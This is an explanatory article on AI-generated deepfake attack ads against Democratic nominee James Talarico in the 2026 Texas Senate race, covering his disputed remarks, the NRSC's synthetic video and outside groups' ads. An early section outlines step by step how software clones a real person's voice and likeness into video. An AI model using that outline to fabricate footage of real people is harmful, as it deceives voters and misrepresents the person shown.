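# AI attack ads against James Talarico in the 2026 Texas Senate race

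## The Texas Senate race and the remarks the ads drew on

During the 2026 United States Senate race in Texas, the Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, and several Republican and conservative groups ran ads showing an AI-generated version of the Democratic nominee, James Talarico. The two best known are a June ad from Citizens for Sanity, in which Talarico appears in a dress and sings to a tune from *The Sound of Music*, and the Paxton campaign's September ad "King James", in which Talarico delivers a speech he never gave.

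Ads like these are deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered video, audio or images that realistically show a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. The AI-generated Talarico in the ads spoke some lines that the real Talarico had written or said and others that he had not. Background on the race helps readers tell them apart, as does knowing that Republicans spent much of the year quoting two remarks he made in 2021 against him.

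### The candidates and the calendar

Talarico, a former public school teacher, was 37 at the election and had represented an Austin-area district in the Texas House of Representatives since 2019. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that he was training to become a pastor in the Presbyterian Church (USA), the country's largest Presbyterian denomination, and was on leave from his seminary degree during the campaign. His message combined the command to love thy neighbor with an attack on the political influence of billionaires.

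Paxton had been the state's attorney general since 2015 and faced legal trouble for most of that time. *Ken Paxton falsely claims James Talarico is a vegan*, a PolitiFact fact-check (McCullough, 2026), summarizes the cases. A state grand jury indicted Paxton for securities fraud in 2015, and the case ended in 2024 when he agreed to pay $300,000 in restitution without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023 the Republican-controlled Texas House impeached him on allegations of bribery and abuse of office, and the state Senate, also controlled by Republicans, acquitted him.

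Both men campaigned on their Christianity. Paxton credited God with delivering him from the impeachment and told audiences that Talarico's theology had little to do with scripture. Talarico was asking churchgoing and moderate Republicans to vote for him because of his faith, so anything that made it look strange or insincere threatened an appeal that Texas Democrats usually lack.

Talarico opened his campaign in September 2025 and won the Democratic primary on March 3, 2026, against US Representative Jasmine Crockett. In the Republican primary that day, neither Paxton nor the sitting senator, John Cornyn, won a majority, so they went to a runoff on May 26. Cornyn spent roughly $100 million on ads attacking Paxton's record and lost by nearly 28 percentage points, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). By then, spending on airtime for the primaries and runoffs had reached more than $168 million,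 a national record according to the tracking firm AdImpact. The general election was on November 3.

Before James Talarico's victory, no Democrat had won a Senate seat in Texas since Lloyd Bentsen in 1988. Beto O'Rourke came closest in 2018, losing to Ted Cruz by 2.6 points (Radcliffe, 2026, *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*). Talarico's win was also the party's first in any statewide race since 1994, as Elliott (2026) reported on election night in *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race, First Democrat to Win Statewide*.

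### How software makes a video of a real person

The usual method has few steps, and one person can carry out all of them.

1. The operator collects pictures of the target, ideally sharp ones from several angles, and a sample of the target's recorded speech.
2. A voice-cloning program takes the speech sample and produces a voice with the same pitch, accent and rhythm. It will read aloud any text the operator types.
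3. The operator writes the script, along with a description of the scene: the room, the clothes, the gestures, the camera angle.
4. A video model turns the description and the reference pictures into moving images. Developers train such a model on a very large collection of video. In the most common design it starts from random visual noise and removes the noise in many small steps, steered by the description and the pictures, until it has a run of frames that fits both. Some tools generate the sound at the same time. Others take a finished voice track and shape the mouth to match it.
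5. The operator makes several versions of each shot, discards those where a hand or a face has gone wrong, and joins the rest in ordinary editing software, with music and captions.

Ten years earlier, a campaign that wanted such a scene could hire an impersonator, a set and a film crew, but viewers would see that it was an impersonator. It could also pay visual-effects artists to put the opponent's face on an actor, which took weeks of skilled work and a budget like a film studio's. The first deepfakes, which spread online from late 2017, automated the face swap, but their makers still had to find or film a body double and train a model on a large set of images of the person they wanted to copy. Current tools require neither a body double nor that training, so a campaign pays mostly for a software subscription and the time of a writer and an editor.

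Talarico was an easy subject for AI ads because good pictures and clean audio of him were publicly available. He had become known through online clips of his sermons, interviews and floor speeches.

None of the ads' makers appears to have said which software they used. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for Senate races, released the first of the ads in March. The Texas Tribune described the Talarico in that ad as AI-generated but didn't name a tool. The steps above therefore describe the general method, and any one team may have worked differently.

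Republicans could quote Talarico without using AI. Paxton's first ad of the general election, on May 27, used the two 2021 remarks and another about eating less meat, and called Talarico "too low-T for Texas", meaning low in testosterone. The Club for Growth, a wealthy conservative group, had compiled clips of the same moments a day earlier.

### "God is nonbinary"

Talarico said this on the Texas House floor in 2021, during the debate on House Bill 25. The bill required public school students to play on sports teams that matched their biological sex, and he opposed it.

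Talarico almost certainly gave the speech on October 14. The Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2021) omits the speech but prints a reply to it from that day's debate. Just before the vote, Republican Matt Schaefer said that a colleague had invoked the Book of Genesis, and that in Genesis God creates human beings male and female. The House then advanced the bill 76 to 54, with Talarico voting against it.

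The three words were part of a longer argument, which O'Neil (2026) quotes at some length in *NOTE TO TALARICO*, a hostile opinion piece in the conservative Daily Signal. Talarico said that the opening lines of Genesis use two Hebrew words for God, a masculine noun for divinity and a feminine noun for spirit. He concluded that "God is both masculine and feminine, and everything in between", and followed this with the line that Republicans later clipped. He then cited the verse in which God makes human beings in the divine image, arguing that if the image includes all of that, transgender children carry it too, and there is "nothing wrong with them". This was a religious reply to the religious case for the bill. The Washington Blade reported that he addressed this part to his "fellow believers" in the chamber and complained that supporters of such bills had been using the Bible against trans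 kids.

In a February 2026 statement to the Tribune, Talarico defended the same conclusion with a different text, the Apostle Paul's letter to the Galatians, which says there is neither male nor female in Christ. He said that anyone who objected should take it up with Paul. He cited Paul again in a podcast interview after the primary, which the Daily Caller News Foundation's *James Talarico Says Christians Don’t Care About God’s Gender* described as doubling down. By late May, with Paxton as his opponent, he made some concession about his tone, telling CBS News that he had been "intentionally provocative" and had meant that human categories cannot define God, according to the transcript in Grabien's *James Talarico Doubles on His God Is ‘Non-Binary’ Comment*. In another exchange, transcribed in Grabien's *Talarico*, he gave the same explanation and added that the idea was "not controversial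 theologically".

Talarico has a point, and O'Neil partly concedes it. O'Neil accepts that God stands outside creation and so outside human ideas of sex, but he objects to the rest of the argument. He argues that Hebrew's only word for "spirit" is feminine, so the grammar proves nothing about God, and that the Bible uses masculine pronouns for God throughout. He also objects to "nonbinary", a modern word for people who identify as neither male nor female. Applying it to God, he says, implies something about human beings that Genesis contradicts. The appeal to Galatians has a separate weakness, since the verse describes believers and not God's nature. The two men disagree less about whether God has a sex than about what follows for transgender children, which was also the subject of the 2021 debate.

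### "Six sexes"

The other remark is about six months older. It comes from a House Public Education Committee hearing on House Bill 4042, an earlier school sports bill by the Republican Cole Hefner. PinkNews' *Texas lawmaker explains in the simplest of terms* (2021) dates the hearing to April 20, 2021.

The Washington Times reported at the time that Talarico asked Hefner how many sexes there are, and Hefner answered two. Talarico replied that "modern science obviously recognizes that there are many more than two biological sexes". He said there were six, which had surprised him too, and listed combinations of the X and Y chromosomes. Most people have either two X chromosomes or an X and a Y, but a small share are born with another combination, such as a single X, or two X's and a Y. Talarico asked Hefner how the bill would treat intersex children, whose bodies do not fit either standard pattern,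 given that it assumed there were only two sexes.

The chromosome variations are real, and a bill that sorts children by sex has to deal with them. Talarico's argument was weak because it counted each chromosome pattern as a separate sex. He had told the committee that he was not a scientist, but his office defended the statement when reporters asked about it the following week, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

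The remark also changed as Republicans repeated it. On the night he won the runoff, Paxton got the wording about right, describing an opponent "who thinks God is nonbinary and that there's actually six biological sexes". (In the same sentence he called Talarico a vegan, which PolitiFact rated false.) But he was also using the nickname "Six-Gender Jimmy", and both President Trump and the chairman of the Republican National Committee said Talarico believed in six *genders*. That is a different claim, because gender in this sense concerns identity and Talarico had been talking about chromosomes.

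On Fox News on September 9, 2026, Talarico withdrew his claim that there are six sexes. The Washington Examiner's *Talarico says he ‘missed the mark’ in claiming there are ‘six sexes’* reports that the interview, on *The Story with Martha MacCallum*, was his first on the network in the general election. He said, "There are not six sexes. There are two," and explained that he had put it badly and had meant two sexes plus a small percentage of people with "genetic abnormalities".

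### The argument over what the remarks show

Talarico generally responded that Paxton was clipping his "cringey comments" to distract from "his career of corruption". Republicans replied that the clips represented him fairly. The Washington Examiner's *James Talarico’s problematic ‘God is nonbinary’ timeline* (2026), an opinion column built around a timeline by the commentator Guy Benson, makes this case most directly. It argues that Talarico cannot blame a remark on the excesses of 2021 if he was indignantly defending it only the month before, and that his voting record matches his rhetoric anyway.

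The record came up again in September, when Talarico said in the same Fox interview that he opposed transgender athletes in girls' sports where safety or fairness was at risk. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that he explained his old votes by saying the bills were too broad and he had backed amendments to narrow them. Paxton answered that Talarico had voted against two such bills and called the new position one more of his "lies and flip-flops". Equality Texas, an LGBTQ rights group that praised Talarico's record in the legislature, said it expected better of him.

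The House Journal supports part of Talarico's account. On October 14, 2021, he voted for an amendment that would have applied House Bill 25 only in districts whose boards chose such a policy by a supermajority, and for another that would have limited it to schools with a licensed counselor on every campus. Both failed. But before either came up, he had voted for an amendment that would have killed the bill, and he argued on the floor that the bill wronged children, a stronger objection than that it was too broad. He also said in 2021 that some things matter more than perfectly fair competition in sports. These votes and statements make it hard to conclude that he wanted a narrower ban.

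The Republican argument is fairly strong for "God is nonbinary". Talarico regretted the provocation but kept defending the idea. After the primary, he told The New York Times that he still held the principle behind his old comments, that trans people deserve dignity and equality. The argument is weaker for "six sexes", a clumsy description of a real medical fact, which he plainly took back eight weeks before the election.

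## The March video of Talarico reading his old posts

Candidates in the Texas primaries were already using AI in their ads when national Republicans made a deepfake of Talarico. On January 16, 2026, Paxton's campaign released a 39-second video of fake versions of John Cornyn and Jasmine Crockett dancing together. The Dallas Observer's *AI Jasmine Crockett Two-Steps With John Cornyn* describes them two-stepping in a honky-tonk in cowboy boots, swing dancing in the Senate and waltzing in front of the Capitol. Paxton's team mixed these scenes with real clips of the two complimenting each other. The joke started with Cornyn, who told a reporter in 2024 that passing bills is hard without a "dance partner" and that he had offered to be Crockett's.

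Few viewers could have taken the dancing for real. The Texas Tribune pointed to the stiff movements and the faceless people in the background in its survey of AI ads in the primaries. Paxton's campaign also included an AI disclaimer in tiny type at the very end, which described the footage as "satire that does not represent real events".

Cornyn told CBS Texas that Paxton's ad was "absolutely silly" and "pathetic". He argued that people who see a phony ad will decide that "the whole thing's phony, including the message". His campaign released its own AI ad the same day, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *John Cornyn’s Campaign Uses Very Tactic He Called ‘Phony’ The Same Day*. The ad portrayed US Representative Wesley Hunt, the third major candidate in the Republican primary, as a mere "show dog" and showed him posing with a Pomeranian. It looked more polished than Paxton's video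 and had no AI disclaimer. Hunt said Cornyn should use more AI, since it made him look younger. Asked about the contradiction, Cornyn's spokesman attacked Hunt's record.

On March 17, during the runoff, Cornyn's campaign used AI against Paxton in a parody of the B-52s song "Love Shack". The ad showed an AI-generated Paxton in a car with two women, their faces hidden behind black squares reading "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2". Fox 7 Austin's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated ‘Love Shack’ parody ad* explains that the lyrics drew on Paxton's 2023 impeachment trial. Trial records showed that he had taken Uber rides under the name "Dave P." to the apartment of a woman with whom he was allegedly having an affair.

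Democrats used AI in the primaries too. In December 2025 Crockett posted a video of herself and Donald Trump as babies, an obvious cartoon. Her February 8 ad, which ends with her standing among a huge crowd of supporters, is harder to judge. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) says without qualification that she used AI to inflate the crowd. The evidence is good but not conclusive. Google's chatbot Gemini identified the image as made with Google's AI, and the Tribune noticed blurred faces and bodies away from the center. Crockett's campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft" and did not say whether AI was involved.

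Talarico had also appeared in this cartoonish material, in AI images Cornyn posted of him as "Taxula", a vampire in a suit clutching a tax bill. The video that national Republicans released in March was different because it looked like Talarico talking.

### Eighty-five seconds to camera

The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which was backing Cornyn in the Republican runoff, posted the video on March 11, eight days after Talarico won his primary. In the video, an AI-generated version of Talarico, voice included, stands before a Texas flag in a blazer and open-collared shirt. It beams at the camera and reads from social media posts that the real Talarico made years earlier.

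The NRSC had tried the method five months earlier on Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. During the government shutdown of October 2025, Schumer told the politics site Punchbowl News that "every day gets better for us". Punchbowl published the remark only as text, so the NRSC made a 30-second ad with a fake Schumer saying it. WUFT's *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), an NPR report, records that even journalists at conservative outlets were uneasy. One of them, Ramsey Touchberry of the Washington Examiner, wrote that this was the first time the NRSC had gone as far as faking a video of an opponent. Joanna Rodriguez, the committee's communications director, posted "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose" on X in answer to the critics.

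In the NRSC transcript of that ad, the fake Schumer says one line twice. The fake Talarico speaks for well over a minute. CNN treated the Talarico video as new because, as Dale reported in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, no earlier NRSC video had shown a fake candidate talking for so long in so lifelike a way. The 85-second video has room for moods and little jokes, so viewers come away with an impression of a person instead of just a repeated quotation.

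Dale asked Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, how realistic the video was. Farid called the face and voice "very good" and the video as a whole "hyper-realistic", apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture. He did not think most people would immediately know it was fake.

The editing may have helped with that mismatch. Max Flugrath, a Democratic strategist, points out in The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops* that the text of the posts covers the synthetic Talarico's mouth as he reads. Flugrath thinks the NRSC wanted him to seem slightly "off". It is at least as likely that the text was put there to hide flaws, since the mouth is where this kind of fake most often goes wrong. Flugrath also describes a hollow, echoing voice that repeats certain words and, after the last post, a scream from a 2025 TikTok meme that uses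 it to mark a painful failure.

### What Talarico wrote and what the NRSC added

The NRSC published a full transcript with its press release, so anyone can check the script against the posts. Tuquero (2026) confirmed in the PolitiFact article *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that the posts are genuine. Four of the five excerpts are from 2021, and the fifth is from 2013. The AI-generated Talarico also makes six remarks around the excerpts, and Dale found no evidence that the real Talarico ever made them.

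| Remark before the post | What the post was about | Remark after the post |
|---|---|---|
| "Oh I remember this one." | Radicalized white men as the greatest domestic terrorist threat (2021) | "So true, so true." |
| "Oh I love this one too!" | His office adding pronouns to its business cards to welcome trans Texans (2021) | |
| "Oh this one is touching." | Telling Christians who used scripture against trans kids that God is nonbinary (2021) | |
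| | Being open, as a white man, to "the same radicalization" (2021) | "Should have been a preacher." |
| "Oh and best for last!" | Being the only teenage boy at a Planned Parenthood march in 2004 (2013) | |

In the transcript, the synthetic Talarico speaks about 170 words, roughly 30 of them invented. The invented words make the video appear to show the nominee in the present, looking back over his old posts and loving every one. If he only read the posts aloud, viewers could wonder whether he still agreed with them.

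At the time, the real Talarico told The New York Times that he stood by the principles behind those comments but "probably would have said them differently", The Texas Tribune reported. He did not disown the posts, so "So true" does not wildly misrepresent his views. But the NRSC invented his delight and vanity. It also has him joke at his own expense, "Should have been a preacher", when he was training to be one.

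The synthetic Talarico reads the sentence about radicalized white men, a second voice repeats only the words "White men", and then he says "So true, so true". He seems to be agreeing with the echo, which omits "radicalized", a qualifier central to the sentence's meaning. The NRSC also omitted the word from its press release, which accused Talarico of "calling white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat to our country".

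The NRSC also cut the start of that post. Talarico wrote it after a gunman killed eight people at three Atlanta-area spas on March 16, 2021, and it opened with three short lines recalling attacks on Black churchgoers, Mexican American shoppers and Asian Americans at a spa. Without those lines, the post sounds like a general opinion about white men instead of a response to mass murder. The NRSC could easily have known about them, because Fox News quoted them in a critical article in September 2025 for which Rodriguez supplied a comment.

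Later in the same thread, Talarico wrote "There but for the grace of God go I" and said that he too was susceptible to "the same radicalization". He was including himself among the people he was warning about, and crediting his upbringing for the difference between him and them. The NRSC moved these lines to after the posts about business cards and God, where "the same radicalization" has nothing nearby to refer to and his self-criticism sounds like rambling. The second voice picks out "White boy" from these lines.

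Talarico gave a source for his claim about terrorism in his next post, which linked to a CNN article about a Department of Homeland Security report. The report, written during Trump's first term, found white supremacist extremists to be the deadliest domestic terror threat. (Karlis, defending the post in the San Antonio Current, instead cites a federal report from May 2021, two months after Talarico wrote.) "Radicalized white men" is a looser phrase than "white supremacist extremists", and Republicans could fairly object to it. Viewers of the video could not tell that Talarico had based his claim on a report.

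In the press release, the NRSC's spokeswoman said voters would reject Talarico's statements "advocating for open borders", but none of the five posts in the video mentions the border or immigration.

### The AI disclaimer

The words "AI GENERATED" appear in the bottom right corner for almost the whole video. By Dale's timing, they first appear soon after the start, in small type above the NRSC's logo, for about three seconds. They then shrink and fade for more than a minute while the synthetic Talarico speaks. The slightly larger, darker version returns for the last five seconds.

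Farid, who examines manipulated video for a living, said he missed the disclaimer on first viewing. He thought people scrolling through X or YouTube would not notice it. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, called it "all but invisible" and said it was more like an admission of wrongdoing than an attempt at openness.

By the standards of the Texas primaries, though, the NRSC's disclosure was good. Cornyn's ad against Hunt had no AI disclaimer, and Paxton's dancing video had one only in its last seconds. Texas law did not require a disclaimer. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told Dale that campaigns seemed to be moving from hiding their use of AI to disclosing it to viewers. The NRSC did announce in its press release that it had used AI, but most people who came across the video on their phones would have had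 only the label in the corner of the screen to go by.

A bigger label might not have helped either. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, said research suggests disclaimers do not stop false ads from persuading voters (Reuters, *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, 2026).

### "His own words"

The NRSC's defence was that it had used AI "to visualize Talarico reading his own words", as its release put it. Rodriguez said Democrats were "panicking" at hearing those words. A person familiar with the committee's thinking told Dale that "all we have done is visualize them for voters using a modern tool", but had no comment when Dale then asked about the added remarks.

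It is hard to see what the comment could have been. The defence covers about 140 of the 170 words, and for those it has some merit. Voters are entitled to know what a candidate has written, and a video reaches people who would never read a five-year-old thread. The NRSC also behaved better than Republican Mike Collins's Senate campaign in Georgia, which had a fake version of the Democratic incumbent, Jon Ossoff, say he had "only seen a farm on Instagram". But "all we have done" is false, because the NRSC also wrote new lines for Talarico and had his cloned voice speak them. It had already stretched the same defence in October with the Schumer ad, which ended on a wide grin (Newsday, 2025, in an Associated Press report) that could not have come from a printed interview.

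Public Citizen objected to the footage. In the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, Weissman argued that voters have "no realistic way" to know they are watching a fake. The group added that the video appeared "intentionally designed to deceive".

The transcript partly supports the NRSC on this point. A narrator opens and closes the video by calling it "a dramatic reading of James Talarico's most memorable tweets." From this, the echoes and the scream, most viewers can tell that somebody is making fun of Talarico, but not that Talarico himself isn't in the video. Politicians and celebrities do read old posts on camera for laughs, so a viewer could easily think that he had recorded such a reading and that Republicans had then edited it to mock him. "No realistic way" is a little too strong, since there is a disclaimer, but Farid's experience suggests that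 it is close to the truth. Intent is harder to establish. A committee trying to fool everyone would hardly have announced the trick to the press, but the disclaimer would have been legible if the NRSC had wanted viewers to notice it.

Talarico's campaign said little about the difference between the posts and the asides. In its first statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026), the campaign complained of "stale attacks" and did not mention AI. Its spokesman, JT Ennis, soon accused Republicans of making "deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans".

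When the Schumer ad came out, Farid had suggested that campaigns instead show a photograph of the politician with the quotation over it, as they have long done. The NRSC could have used every one of Talarico's posts that way, but the ad would not have had the smile, the voice or the line "So true, so true".

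## Two ads by outside groups: Talarico singing in a dress and Talarico as a surgeon

Talarico had written most of the words in the NRSC's March video, which was not true of the two AI ads that outside groups made about him over the summer. In June, Citizens for Sanity showed him in a dress, singing a parody of a show tune. In August, the American Principles Project showed him as a doctor about to operate on a little girl. Both ads were about medical treatment for transgender minors. Talarico has a voting record on that subject, and the day before the first ad came out, he took a position that both supporters and opponents found hard to reconcile with his votes.

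### Fifteen seconds in a dress

On June 9, Reagan Reese of the conservative Daily Caller reported that Citizens for Sanity was spending six figures on a new ad in Texas. Griffing relayed the report for the media site Mediaite in *Pro-Trump PAC Drops AI-Generated Attack Ad of James Talarico In a Dress*. In the 15-second ad, an AI-generated Talarico wears the black dress and apron of Maria, Julie Andrews's character in *The Sound of Music*, and sings new words to "My Favorite Things". The new lyrics put boys in the white dresses of the original, describe girls who take hormones until they grow mustaches, and list "changing the gender of all your offspring" among the favorite things.

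The ad has no AI disclaimer, according to The Advocate's *Republicans run bizarre AI deepfake ad showing James Talarico singing*. The magazine also noted that the melody differs from the one in the film, so viewers have to recognize the song from the words and the costume. Copyright may be the reason for the different melody, but the group has not explained it.

"Six figures" could mean anything from $100,000 to just under $1 million, and none of the reports named the stations. The San Antonio Current compared the purchase with Talarico's first ad buy of the general election, which cost $800,000 and put Spanish-language spots on Telemundo during World Cup matches. The dress ad was a modest buy in a race where Republicans had already spent far more attacking each other, but it got much wider attention than the money alone would have bought. *The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache*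 (Egan and Stein, 2026) reported that the group "proudly leaked" the size of the buy. Democrats shared the ad too, and the Current credited its picture of the ad to the Democratic Party's Instagram account.

Talarico's campaign had to decide whether to respond publicly to the ad. According to Egan and Stein, a loud condemnation or a legal threat would bring it more viewers, while silence would leave it unanswered for anyone who believed it. When PolitiFact asked about the AI ads a week later, Talarico's spokesman JT Ennis accused "special interests in DC" of distorting the candidate's likeness.

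Tuquero found in Meta's public library of political ads that the Citizens for Sanity AI ads had drawn roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by June 22, which is the best figure for the online audience. That total covers the whole series, not just the dress ad, and includes repeat views by the same person. Tuquero also described the dress ad as "viewed millions of times" online.

There is no good evidence that the dress ad aired again in the fall. Legum (2026), in *GOP super PAC quietly launches outlandish smear against Talarico*, found that Talarico's opponents spent $37 million on ads about trans issues from September 6 to 30. More than $35 million of that came from Texas PAC (created by Senate Republican leaders), Trump's MAGA Inc. and Elon Musk's America PAC. All three are super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. If Citizens for Sanity bought time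 for the dress ad that month, it spent very little by comparison.

### Citizens for Sanity and the rest of the series

Reporters disagreed about what kind of organization Citizens for Sanity is. Griffing called it a political action committee, Egan and Stein a super PAC, and Tuquero a nonprofit. The difference matters mostly for donors, because a super PAC has to report its contributors to the Federal Election Commission and a political nonprofit usually does not. Tuquero is probably right, because Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, called it a "dark money group", meaning one that keeps its donors secret, which fits a nonprofit better.

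The group spent $93 million during the 2022 midterms, according to the Daily Caller. Its television ads that year attacked Democrats over crime, immigration and transgender athletes. The New York Sun's *Conservative Group Takes Aim at Democratic ‘Wokeism’ With Ads Targeting Latino Voters* described the group's billboards, which were written as if they came from the left. One, in Philadelphia and Chicago, read "Protect pregnant men from climate discrimination". The message on another was to open the jails, close the schools and vote progressive.

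The dress ad repeats a joke the group made in 2022, when it wrote absurd slogans for an imaginary progressive. Passing drivers could see that no actual candidate had said them. Four years later, the group could attribute the slogans to a real candidate by name and show his face.

An outside group also has less to lose from this than a candidate does. Tuquero cites a November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organization, which found that campaigns were wary of generative AI because they feared how the press and public would react. Citizens for Sanity had no name on the ballot to protect, and it seems to have wanted the reaction. (Paxton's campaign had already used AI against Cornyn, so the fear was clearly not universal.)

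The dress ad was one of six AI ads about Talarico that the group posted over several days. Tuquero describes three of the others in some detail:

- In one, the synthetic Talarico is a disheveled preacher standing in the middle of a street with a "God is nonbinary" sign around his neck. He proclaims that Jesus was "a radical feminist" who helped him reckon with his whiteness and masculinity. A woman hurries three children past and tells them not to make eye contact.
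- In another, he sweeps the ground in front of a border fence and rolls out a mat reading "Everybody is welcome", while tattooed men with guns cheer.
- A third has two women discussing a new language called "Talarico". It mocks his use of the phrase "neighbors with a uterus" where most people would say women.

The series also seems to have used the claim that Talarico "loves trans children", which Tuquero traced to a podcast.

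Talarico had compared the ideal southern border to a porch that has a big welcome mat but also "a lock on the door". Paxton's first general-election ad used a real recording of him but cut it off before he mentioned the lock. The comedian Bill Maher criticized that edit on his HBO show, according to the Dallas Observer's *Fact-checking Ken Paxton’s Senate campaign commercial*. Citizens for Sanity's border ad then used AI to turn the misleading quotation into a scene. A suspicious viewer of Paxton's ad could look up the rest of the sentence, but the AI ad has no original recording to find.

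On the day the dress ad was released, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, posted a picture on Facebook of what appeared to be a female Talarico. According to a check PolitiFact ran with Google's Gemini, Google AI had edited or generated "most or all" of the picture. The White House official Stephen Miller had also called Talarico, who is not transgender, a "transgender senate candidate". The picture and the remark suggest that Talarico is one of the transgender people he defends, and make no claim about policy. The dress suggests the same to anyone watching the ad with the sound off.

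### "Dr. Talarico" and the 1964 "Daisy" ad

The American Principles Project, a conservative group that campaigns against gender transition for minors, posted its 30-second ad *Dr. Talarico* (2026) on YouTube on August 7. It remakes the most famous attack ad in American politics.

Lyndon Johnson's presidential campaign paid to air the original once, on September 7, 1964. A small girl in a field counts the petals she pulls off a daisy, making a few mistakes. When she reaches nine, a man's voice takes over and counts down from ten as the camera closes in on her eye. At zero a nuclear explosion fills the screen, and Johnson tells viewers that these are the stakes. The ad never mentions his opponent, Barry Goldwater, but viewers made the connection because Goldwater had talked loosely about nuclear weapons. News programs then replayed the ad to many more people.

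In the remake described in Raw Story's *‘Jail time’ calls surge as 'insane' right-wing AI attack ad airs* (2026), a girl plucks petals in a grassy field and then lies in a hospital bed wearing an oxygen mask. A doctor tells her to "keep counting", as anesthetists do while a patient goes under, so the count leads to surgery instead of the original ad's missile launch. The doctor turns out to be the AI-generated Talarico. A narrator says that "the trans industry preys on confused children".

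Johnson's admen left Goldwater out of their ad and let viewers decide how dangerous he was, whereas the American Principles Project fabricated footage of Talarico doing something he had never done.

Raw Story's headline describes the ad as airing, but the article doesn't mention an ad buy or any stations. It also doesn't mention an AI disclaimer, so it is uncertain whether the ad had one. The article says the group released the ad on Paxton's behalf, and *Pro-Paxton PAC reimagines Cold-War era LBJ ad* (Giatti, 2026) also attributes it to a committee supporting him. Sophie Hurwitz of Mother Jones, in an analysis that Raw Story quotes, called it perhaps "the Paxton campaign's most egregious attack yet", but the ad came from an outside group and not from his campaign.

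Hurwitz doubted that the remake would work, because earlier remakes had not. Bob Dole made a version about teenage drug use in 1996 and lost. Hillary Clinton's campaign returned to the ad in 2016, and she lost too. This is weak evidence, since candidates can lose for many reasons other than one ad.

Gender-transition treatment was also in the Texas news because Paxton, as attorney general, had reached a $10 million settlement with Texas Children's Hospital. The hospital was alleged to have billed Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, for gender-transition treatments that the program didn't cover. The settlement prompted a critical look at Talarico's votes in *Talarico’s Gender Mutilation Record Comes Under Fire in Texas Senate Race* (Waltens, 2026). Waltens names the treatments in the case as puberty blockers (drugs that pause puberty) and hormones, whereas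 the ad showed a child on an operating table.

### "The trans children who showed up yesterday"

Much of the Republican material on this subject comes from one answer Talarico gave on *A Superbloom Podcast* in 2023. The host asked him to name something he loved besides family and friends. Talarico said he was giving his answer only because it was on his mind, and named "the trans children who showed up yesterday at the State Capitol". He said they had come "to advocate for their humanity" and added, "They shouldn't have to, but it was an inspiration to watch."

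Talarico was referring to specific children who were protesting Senate Bill 14, which would ban gender-transition treatment for minors in Texas. He then explained that Democrats had delayed the debate by a few days with a procedural objection, and he called the treatment "life-saving health care", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *James Talarico Conveniently Comes Out Against Child Sex Changes*.

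*Texas Senate Candidate Raises Eyebrows With Answer to What He Loves* (Cohen, 2026) dates the episode to May 11, 2023, while PolitiFact dates it to August. The earlier date must be closer to the recording, because Talarico spoke while the bill was still delayed, and the House debated it on May 12. The full video probably went up on YouTube in August.

Republicans shortened the answer when they used it. The conservative site The Daily Wire found the clip in March 2026. That month the Republican National Committee's research account on X posted the exchange as a question and the answer "Trans children", and the post drew 1.3 million views, according to Common Dreams. Paxton's May ad used only "I love the trans children". The Dallas Observer pointed out that the word "the" reveals the edit, because people don't normally say "the trans children" when they mean the whole group.

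By June 8, a Paxton press release had described Talarico as loving trans children "the most" after friends and family, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Paxton Accuses Talarico of Flip-Flopping on Gender-Transition Procedures for Minors* (2026). But the host had not asked him to rank anything. The release's headline called him "TalaCreepo", and the shortened quotation mainly supports that nickname.

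Republicans could fairly have used the full answer against him. It shows that he admired the protesters, opposed the bill and thought the treatments saved lives, all of which many Texas voters would dislike.

### His votes, and what he said in June

Senate Bill 14 prohibited doctors from giving anyone under 18 puberty blockers, hormones or surgery for gender transition, and barred public money for those treatments. Texas Impact's *Transcript of the House Floor Debate of SB14* (2023) records the arguments. Tom Oliverson, the Republican physician who presented the bill, said systematic reviews had rated the evidence for the treatments low or very low in quality, and he listed risks that included infertility and blood clots. Julie Johnson, a Democrat, asked why he trusted parents to decide about vaccines but not about these treatments.

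Talarico voted against the bill. Before the vote, he said it was "not about science or medicine, and certainly not about keeping kids safe", and that he thought it was about discriminating against transgender people, according to The Advocate. The House passed it 87 to 56, and it took effect that September.

PolitiFact's Ellen Hine found that he also voted for all 18 failed Democratic amendments, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). One would have reduced the bill to a ban on surgery for minors. Talarico asked for a provision to end the ban if state health officials found high-quality, long-term studies showing that certain therapies were safe and effective.

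Three years later, on June 8, 2026, the host of the *Cogdell Law Uncensored* podcast, Dan Cogdell, asked Talarico whether he was too liberal for Texas. Talarico said, "I oppose gender reassignment surgeries for minors." Cogdell had defended Paxton at the 2023 impeachment trial and then endorsed Talarico. By the fall, Talarico also supported a national ban on such surgeries.

Paxton responded the same day, calling the statement "the latest example of Talarico masquerading as a moderate". The Daily Wire called it part of a rebrand by a "radical leftist". The Advocate, an LGBTQ magazine that does not support Paxton, also described the statement as seemingly inconsistent with Talarico's earlier views.

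Ennis first answered that the bill could have harmed children with rare genetic diseases who were not transgender. That answer is weak because Oliverson had told the House that the bill prohibited the drugs only for gender transition, and he confirmed an exception for children whose puberty begins abnormally early. Ennis's second answer was that Talarico had supported amendments that would have fixed the bill while still banning surgery. The voting record supports this, but a legislator who dislikes a bill loses nothing by voting to narrow it. The vote therefore shows that Talarico preferred a ban on surgery alone to the bill's broader ban, not that he wanted to ban surgery, and nothing he said before the final vote suggests that he did.

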